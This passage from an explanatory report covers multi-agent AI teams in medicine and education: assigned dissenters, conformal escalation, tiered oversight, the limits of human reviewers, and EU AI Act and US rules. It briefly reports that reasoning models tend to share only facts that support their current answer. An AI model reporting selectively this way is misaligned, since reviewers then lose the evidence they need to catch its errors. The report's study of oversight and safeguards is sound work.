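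The protocol is likely to work less well when an agent holds a long patient record instead of one decisive fact. The agent would then have to choose what to share, and Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to choose facts that support their current answer. It is also unclear how much of the gains came from sharing facts and how much from having to object to the leading answer.

*TumorBoard* uses a stricter format. Each agent is responsible for different information, and the system counts agreement on individual claims, each linked to its sources, rather than on the agents' prose. In the lung-cancer case, the breathing tests would stay on record as a sourced claim that the surgeon has to answer, although the format can't help if no agent makes the claim in the first place.

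### An agent assigned to disagree

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, tested a dissenting agent called the Catfish Agent. A moderator first rates the difficulty of each case. On easy cases, the Catfish Agent only reviews the moderator's diagnosis. On harder ones, it joins a panel of specialists and steps in when it finds weak reasoning or an overlooked diagnosis. On the hardest cases, it moves between several panels and picks its own specialty.

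Its tone also varies, from a gentle question when the evidence looks thin to a blunt challenge when everyone agrees at once. In one kidney case, it took the role of a nephrologist and objected that the panel's preferred drug would leave the patient's blood pressure too high, and the panel switched to a different drug.

The Catfish Agent is meant to reduce what Wang and colleagues call silent agreement, in which agents reach a final answer without meaningful discussion. On hard questions from MedQA, this happened in 64% of cases with MedAgents, 61% with MDAgents and 17% with the Catfish Agent. But silent agreement is an unreliable sign of error. With MedAgents, it accounted for 64% of all questions but only 61.9% of wrong answers, so silent answers were slightly less likely to be wrong than those that followed discussion. With MDAgents, it accounted for 61% of questions and 68.1% of wrong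 answers, so silent answers were more likely to be wrong.

Adding the dissenter raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions from 36% to 50%. Accuracy was 39% when the dissenter advised only the moderator, 44% when it joined only the panel, and 45% when it did both but kept a neutral tone. With about 100 questions, the full gain is only just distinguishable from chance, and the five-point difference between the neutral version and the full version is not. The versions also differed in more than the dissenter, because the number of these questions that the moderator classed as intermediate varied from 30 to 43. AFlow, a method that searches automatically for a good sequence of prompts and has no assigned dissenter, scored 48%.

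These are net figures, so they don't show how many correct answers the dissenter turned into wrong ones, which would matter to a hospital. A gain of 14 questions could mean 14 corrected and none lost, or 25 corrected and 11 lost.

HiddenBench gives a clearer answer. When one of four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents had to dissent, accuracy fell by 58 points, as described earlier. The dissenter's own vote can't explain the whole drop. Even if it always chose wrongly, the other three agents' accuracy must have fallen from about 89% to 41%. Dissent therefore overturned correct answers or kept the agents from reaching them. GPT-5 Mini did better with dissent, rising from no correct answers without it to 36.1% when two or three of the four agents were dissenters. Li and colleagues found no amount of dissent that suited all five models they tested.

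A permanent critic can also bias decisions in one direction, as MADRAG's skeptic may have done with essay marks. Anyone who adds a critic should count the correct answers it makes wrong as well as the wrong answers it corrects, and repeat the count after changing the model.

### Different models and more randomness

Mixing models made teams somewhat less one-sided in Okawa's experiments, but it can cost accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, and their mistakes are completely independent. A majority vote is then right with probability

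0.9 × 0.7² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.868,

which is worse than using the best model alone. Real models share many mistakes, so the result would often be lower still. Mixing makes most sense when the models are about equally good and a test has shown that they fail on different cases.

Adding a conventional statistical model to a team provides a different kind of variety, because the agents can't persuade it to change its prediction. When such a model acted as arbiter in the predictions of school failure, it removed most of the effect of a single biased agent.

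Raising the sampling temperature did not reduce accuracy in Okawa's two realistic tasks. Temperatures below about 0.5 worsened both investment returns and agreement with human judgments of chatbot answers. Giving the agents different temperatures between 1.3 and 1.7 improved results and reduced bias.

More randomness also makes the team's recommendations less consistent. If five agents vote independently between two treatments and each picks the team's usual choice 90% of the time, two identical patients get different recommendations in about 2% of cases. If more randomness lowers that 90% to 70%, this rises to 27%. Running the whole team many times and taking the most common result would restore consistency, but it would also bring back the preference that the randomness was meant to reduce.

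### Sending only uncertain cases to a team

*ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with one agent and calls in others only when the first agent's answer is uncertain. Because models often give wrong answers with high confidence, the system judges uncertainty using conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares the model's confidence in a new case with its record on cases whose answers are known.

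For each of *n* known cases, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct answer and calculate a score of 1 − *p*. A high score means that the truth surprised the model. Then choose an acceptable miss rate α and sort the scores. The threshold τ is the *k*th smallest score, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 known cases and α = 0.05, *k* is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest score is 0.80. In a new case, every option with a score of at most 0.80, and so a probability of at least 0.20, goes into the "prediction set".

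| | Radiotherapy | Surgery | Waiting | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Radiotherapy |
| Patient B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Radiotherapy, surgery |

The system accepts the single answer for Patient A. For Patient B, it recruits specialist agents for the remaining options. Each specialist repeatedly searches a medical manual and writes a report. The first agent then makes the final decision.

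On MedQA with GPT-4o, ConfAgents scored 80.2% and took 9 seconds per question, while MedAgents scored 78.8% and took 70 seconds. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but ConfAgents was nearly eight times as fast. A single agent with two worked examples in its prompt scored 72.4% in about one second.

Removing parts of the system shows where the gain came from. These results are for DeepSeek-V3 on MedQA.

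| Version | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 65.7% | 7 |
| ConfAgents | 75.7% | 66 |
| Specialists for every question | 76.5% | 193 |
| Plain confidence cut-off | 67.8% | 110 |
| One search instead of repeated searches | 65.5% | 11 |

Sending only uncertain cases to specialists took a third of the time and kept nearly all the accuracy. But without repeated searches, the system did no better than a single agent. The specialists never talk to each other, so this is evidence that looking up more information helps in uncertain cases, not that discussion does.

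The statistical guarantee also covers only the average across all cases. With α = 0.05, the prediction set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, but the error rate can be higher among answers that skip review. If 40% of cases produce a single option and all the misses fall among them, up to 5 in every 40 unreviewed answers are wrong, or 12.5%.

An average can also hide unequal treatment. If the set contains the right answer for 97% of a majority group and 77% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, the overall rate is still 95%. A hospital would need to check each group's rate separately.

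The guarantee assumes that the new case and the known cases come from the same population. Zhao and colleagues choose known cases that resemble the new one, which is sensible but means the standard guarantee no longer strictly applies. They warn that the method may be unreliable for cases unlike any in its collection. Their published rule also covers only sets of one or more options. It omits the empty set, which occurs when the model gives every option an unusually low probability, although such a case clearly needs help.

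### Passing risky cases upward

ConfAgents calls in more agents when its confidence is low, but leaves referral to a clinician for future work. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) escalates cases based on risk as well as uncertainty, and can ultimately refer them to a doctor. It has up to three agents in the first tier, two in the second and one in the third. Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, states its confidence, gives reasons and recommends whether to escalate the case. A single vote triggers escalation, but the next tier can refuse the case. The second tier accepted 85% of the cases it received, and the third accepted 70%.

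With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 62.0% on a set of triage dilemmas, compared with 57.1% for the next-best methods. It scored 64.6%, compared with 60.6%, on prompts that doctors and others had written to provoke unsafe answers. It led by about one percentage point on two other benchmarks.

The fifth benchmark is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues define its score as harmfulness, so that lower is safer, but rank the highest scores as best. If the definition is right, their system was the least safe of those compared. They used the same benchmark to test which tiers matter, so their finding that the first tier matters most depends on whether a high score means safe or harmful. The finding is plausible, because a dangerous case that the first tier passes as safe never reaches the others.

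Escalation has two other weak points. The system chooses its experts at the start and can't add one later, so escalating a case doesn't help if the right specialist is missing. It also referred cases to humans mainly when its agents had already rated the risk as high or critical, often with high confidence, so it misses dangers that the agents don't recognise.

Six doctors also reviewed 20 triage cases. Their feedback raised the system's score from 8 correct (40%) to 12 (60%), and no correct answer became wrong. The doctors alone averaged 51.8%. If each of the four changes was equally likely to help or hurt, all four would help one time in 16, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. An answer counted as correct if it matched an assigned ethical attitude, such as fairness or aversion to risk, which is not the same as giving the best care.

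### What human reviewers catch

The same six doctors saw a flowchart of what each agent had concluded and why the case had moved up, but this did not lead them to the same view of the system's safety. They agreed moderately on whether a human needed to step in, with a reliability score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The score was only 0.26 for whether the final recommendation was appropriate. It was −0.10, which means no agreement, for whether the system had found the main safety risks.

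Oncologists had similar difficulty. Li and colleagues studied 16 of them, who were more willing to adopt Microsoft's multi-agent system than Copilot. But a record of the agents' steps was no better than links to sources at correcting the oncologists' excessive trust in the summaries. This is the closest evidence here on whether showing people a transcript helps, and it is discouraging, although the sample is small.

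None of these studies compared how well reviewers catch the same wrong recommendation when it comes from a unanimous panel, from a split panel, or with a full transcript. They also involved only clinicians, not teachers. Seeing the agents disagree may well prompt a reviewer to check more carefully. If so, a false consensus would remove the reviewer's reason to check as well as the agents' objections.

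Studies of single AI tools give some idea of what to expect from agent teams. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave 32 physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated trial and predictions from a model. The physicians appeared to rely too heavily on the model even when they had tools for questioning it. People can also rely on AI too little. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, a study of radiotherapy planning, some clinicians ignored the AI's advice out of scepticism while others weighed it case by case.

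Adding independent human reviewers looks more promising. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), 32 professionals looked for dividing cells on slides, first alone and later with AI help. Researchers then combined several people's AI-assisted decisions by majority vote. Compared with one person, a majority of three was about 9% better at accepting correct advice and about 31% better at keeping a correct judgment when the AI was wrong. But majority voting takes three people's time, and spotting cells on a slide is a narrower task than reviewing a treatment plan.

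A single named reviewer can add very little. To stop an error, this person has to look at the evidence, recognise the problem and be able to change the decision. Suppose a reviewer opens the original record in 30% of cases, recognises 70% of the errors there and can overrule the team 80% of the time. The reviewer then stops

0.30 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 17%

of the errors. With enough time to open every record, the same person would stop 56%.

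Time is often the scarcest of these, as in the two-minute tumour-board discussions mentioned earlier. A reviewer who sees only the chair's summary may have time but lack evidence, because the summary of the lung-cancer case might omit the breathing tests. Authority can be missing in less obvious ways, such as when a school makes teachers justify every changed mark in writing but lets them accept the agents' mark with one click. In all these cases, reviewers can be blamed for errors they were in no position to prevent.

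### How far the evidence goes

Field evidence is scarce because most of these systems are still in testing, as *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) confirms for treatment planning. The only field result in the table below comes from the Utah prescription pilot.

The table sorts the safeguards by the evidence given here and counts studies of clinicians working on prepared cases as benchmark tests.

| Tested | Safeguard | Result | Main weakness |
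|---|---|---|---|
| In the field | Doctor checks each prescription renewal | Doctors disagreed with 9% of recommended renewals | No count of wrong renewals they approved |
| On benchmarks | Independent first answers | Vote often as good as debate | Can't supply missing facts |
| On benchmarks | Exchange facts, then decide | Large gains with three models | Agents choose what to share |
| On benchmarks | Assigned dissent | Helps some models | Can overturn correct answers |
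| On benchmarks | Mixed models or temperatures | Less one-sided teams | Weaker models outvote the best; less consistent decisions |
| On benchmarks | Statistical model as arbiter | Limits one biased agent | Weaker when all agents share the bias |
| On benchmarks | Conformal escalation to more agents | Similar accuracy in a third of the time | Confident errors skip review |
| On benchmarks | Tiered review | Gains on four of five benchmarks | Misses risks the agents don't recognise |
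| On benchmarks | Source links and records of agents' steps | Did not correct oncologists' trust | Reviewers may not use them well |
| Argued for only | Conformal escalation to a clinician | – | Depends on the clinician's time |
| Argued for only | Several independent reviewers for a team's advice | Tested only with a single AI tool | Cost |
| Argued for only | Guaranteed time, evidence and authority for the reviewer | – | Reduces the time the system saves |

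## What do current rules require?

As of December 2026, very few AI-specific rules apply to an agent team that recommends a treatment or marks an exam. The European Union has adopted detailed requirements for such systems, but they take effect only in December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, agent teams mostly come under older laws on medical devices, personal data and discrimination.

### Which uses the EU counts as high-risk

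The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its supplier describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppliers may sell a system with a high-risk purpose only if it meets extra requirements.

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. This covers most AI medical devices, and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a 2026 amendment left them in the category. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. In education, the listed purposes are admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests. In public services, they include decisions on essential benefits, such as healthcare, and the triage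 of emergency patients.

The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Marks that count towards a final grade | Practice feedback that doesn't affect grades |
| Admissions | Judging applications | Answering general questions about how to apply |
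| Public benefits | Recommending whether to grant a benefit | Summarising medical reports for an official who also checks them |
| Emergency care | Deciding which patients come first | Estimating recovery times to plan beds |

A high-risk system stays high-risk under the EU AI Act even if a human makes the final decision. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but the European Commission does not count a specific recommendation about a case as preparatory. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, for instance by predicting their health or performance.

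The exemption for summaries seems lenient, given how readily oncologists trusted the summaries they read. It is only safe if the official reviews the underlying information, which a busy official may not do.

These guidelines would not bind the courts even in their final form. The consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, according to *Classification of high risk AI systems* by Salgado Areias and de Sousa Costa. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

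### When the EU duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep using an agent team it bought in 2026 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design did not change significantly, though medical device law would still apply.

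The Act's transparency rules for agents that interact with people have applied since August 2026, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains. The amendment also lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. This could help hospitals check real records for bias.

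### What suppliers and users will have to do

The Act divides most duties between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. The table summarises the main duties in the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

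| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check training and test data for bias and gaps | Ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Records | Build in automatic logs and keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Assign trained, competent people with authority and support |
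| Accuracy | Test against thresholds set in advance and declare the results | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary |

The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups. Providers choose thresholds that suit the intended purpose, so two companies could test similar agent teams against different standards. Providers have to give deployers results for particular groups only "when appropriate".

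The oversight duty addresses several weaknesses that studies have found in human reviewers. Providers must take account of people's tendency to rely too much on automated output, and reviewers must have the authority to reject it. But the Act doesn't expressly require that reviewers have enough time to read the original record. A hospital could give a qualified doctor two minutes per case and argue that it had complied.

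The data duty is difficult to meet for a company that builds a team by writing instructions for another developer's model, because the company may never see the training data. The Act requires the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the company will get. For systems developed without training a model, the data rules cover only the test data, but it is unclear from the text whether this includes a team built on someone else's trained model.

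Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effect of an Annex III system on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to identify the groups it may affect and the risks to those groups, and set out what they will do if something goes wrong.

### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The FDA's current interpretation of these conditions is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January.

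Software that analyses medical images or certain signals fails the first condition, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so an agent team that reads scans is a device. The second and third conditions limit the exemption to software that works with medical information and supports a health professional. The fourth requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the decision isn't meant to rest mainly on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the wording.

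The FDA also relaxed its position on software that offers only one recommendation. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* reports that the agency will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition is hard to apply to an agent team. For example, a doctor who sees only the chair's summary may not be reviewing the full basis for the recommendation. The guidance doesn't resolve this, and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that it never specifically mentions AI.

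Federal discrimination law applies whether a person or an agent team makes a recommendation. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and schools. Title IX covers sex discrimination in education, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers disability discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies these protections, and those against age discrimination, to federally funded health programmes. In 2024, the health department adopted a rule requiring these programmes to check whether their patient-care tools use traits such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those that do. This requirement took effect in May 2025.

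These laws do not protect people on the basis of income, so if an agent team recommended worse treatment for poorer patients, that alone might not violate any of them. Racial bias can also be hard to challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Intent is difficult to prove when a bias shows up only across hundreds of cases.

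State laws differ widely. Since January 2026, Texas has banned using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove intent. From January 2027, businesses must follow California's rules on automated decisions, which cover health and education but mainly affect for-profit companies. These rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a doctor's genuine review can take a system outside them, which is not the case in the EU. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed its start date from February 2026, so hospitals and schools there should check which version is in force.

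The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models in health is not binding anywhere. It recommends independent audits of widely used models after release, with published results broken down by traits such as age, race and disability. This would give patients and researchers information about bias that, under the AI Act, providers have to share only with deployers, and only in some cases.

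### Who answers for an intensive-care recommendation?

Suppose a public hospital in the EU has one free intensive-care bed and several patients who need it. The hospital uses an agent team in which one agent summarises each patient's record, another predicts survival, a third estimates when other beds will become free, and a chair recommends who should get the bed. A doctor makes the final decision. A software company sells the team under its own name, and the agents run on another company's model.

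Once the high-risk duties apply, the software company will be the provider and the hospital the deployer. The doctor supervises the system on the hospital's behalf and is not a separate deployer. The model company has its own duties under the Act and must give the software company the information and access that company needs. The hospital would also have the provider's duties if it had built the team itself or put its own name on the purchased system.

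The Commission's draft regulates linked agents as one system if their combined output influences a decision about a person. The agent that estimates when beds will become free would not be high-risk on its own, but in this team it is part of a high-risk system. Without this rule, a company could avoid regulation by dividing a sensitive decision into steps that each look harmless.

Software that predicts survival to guide treatment will often be a medical device, and triage software is also on the Annex III list. The draft is unclear about whether triage software that is a medical device falls under both the product route and Annex III. If only the product route applies, the duties start eight months later than under Annex III, and the Act doesn't require the hospital to assess the impact on fundamental rights or tell patients that it used the system.

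The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act doesn't specifically require a record of the messages between agents. For this team, a useful log would include what each agent received, its messages, any change to its recommendation, the versions of the model and instructions, and the doctor's decision. From the final ranking alone, a reviewer could not tell whether the chair ignored a correct warning. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, because a family might complain after that. By comparison, the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years.

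A patient who is denied a hospital bed can challenge the hospital without identifying which agent made a mistake. When a decision that significantly affects someone relies on a system listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. They can also complain to the national authority that enforces the Act.

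EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A doctor's involvement may keep a decision outside that restriction, but formal approval alone might not be enough. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it.

A patient could seek compensation by suing the hospital under national medical liability law or the software company for a defective product. The EU's new product liability rules explicitly include software and cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. None of these remedies would give the patient the bed in time, so an urgent case also needs a quick way for another doctor to review the decision.

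### What remains unclear for agent teams

It is unclear when a small change creates a new legal responsibility. An organisation that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Rewriting the chair's persona can change the team's decisions, as it did in the simulated spine surgery department, even though the edit might seem too minor to count. The hospital might not know whether its edit affects compliance until it has tested the whole team again.

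Updates by the model company raise a similar problem, because they can change how the team ranks patients even though neither the hospital nor the software company has edited anything. In the original assessment, providers can plan for some changes, but they can't describe every future model. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

Responsibility is also uncertain when agents come from different suppliers. Suppose a hospital buys a survival predictor from one company and a bed-planning agent from another, then connects them to rank patients. The hospital is probably the provider of the combined system because it chose the new purpose, but it may not have the access or expertise to test how the agents affect each other. The required written agreements with suppliers should help, although suppliers of free, open-source components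 are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

Policy simulations mostly fall outside the high-risk rules because they don't make decisions about individuals. A ministry could ask simulated citizens whether to build a reactor without meeting the duties on accuracy or oversight, even though such simulations have predicted the wrong majority. The gap is harder to defend when a simulated ethics committee recommends a rule for allocating ventilators and a hospital then applies it by hand. The simulation may affect who gets treatment even though no agent assesses a patient. A simulation meant to influence how people vote in a referendum could be high-risk under another part of Annex III.

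### Does the law need special rules for agent teams?

The Commission's preliminary view is that the Act's definitions already cover agents. A good argument for this view is that rules based on a system's purpose apply whether a hospital uses one agent or seven, and they don't become outdated whenever developers change the design. A special law for agent teams would also have to define them, and companies might avoid that definition by combining several roles in one long prompt.

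Medical device companies also object to overlapping rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the industry wanted to meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone. The 2026 amendment rejected that approach, but it allows the Commission to limit duties where device law gives equal or better protection. A specialist quoted by Medical Device Network, however, argues that the AI Act's human oversight requirements are needed for medical devices and should not be delayed for long.

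The argument for rules specific to agent teams is that some failures arise only when agents interact. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren warns that agents acting together can create risks that frameworks designed for a single organisation don't handle well. For example, the diagnostic team built from the best separate models performed poorly, and testing each agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

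Closing most of these gaps doesn't require a new law. The Act already requires testing, logs and risk management for the complete system, so guidelines or technical standards could require providers to record messages between agents and repeat key tests after changing a model or persona. The high-risk duties don't apply to most policy simulations, however. A modest rule could require public bodies to disclose when they relied on simulated people and publish how well the simulation predicted real people's views.
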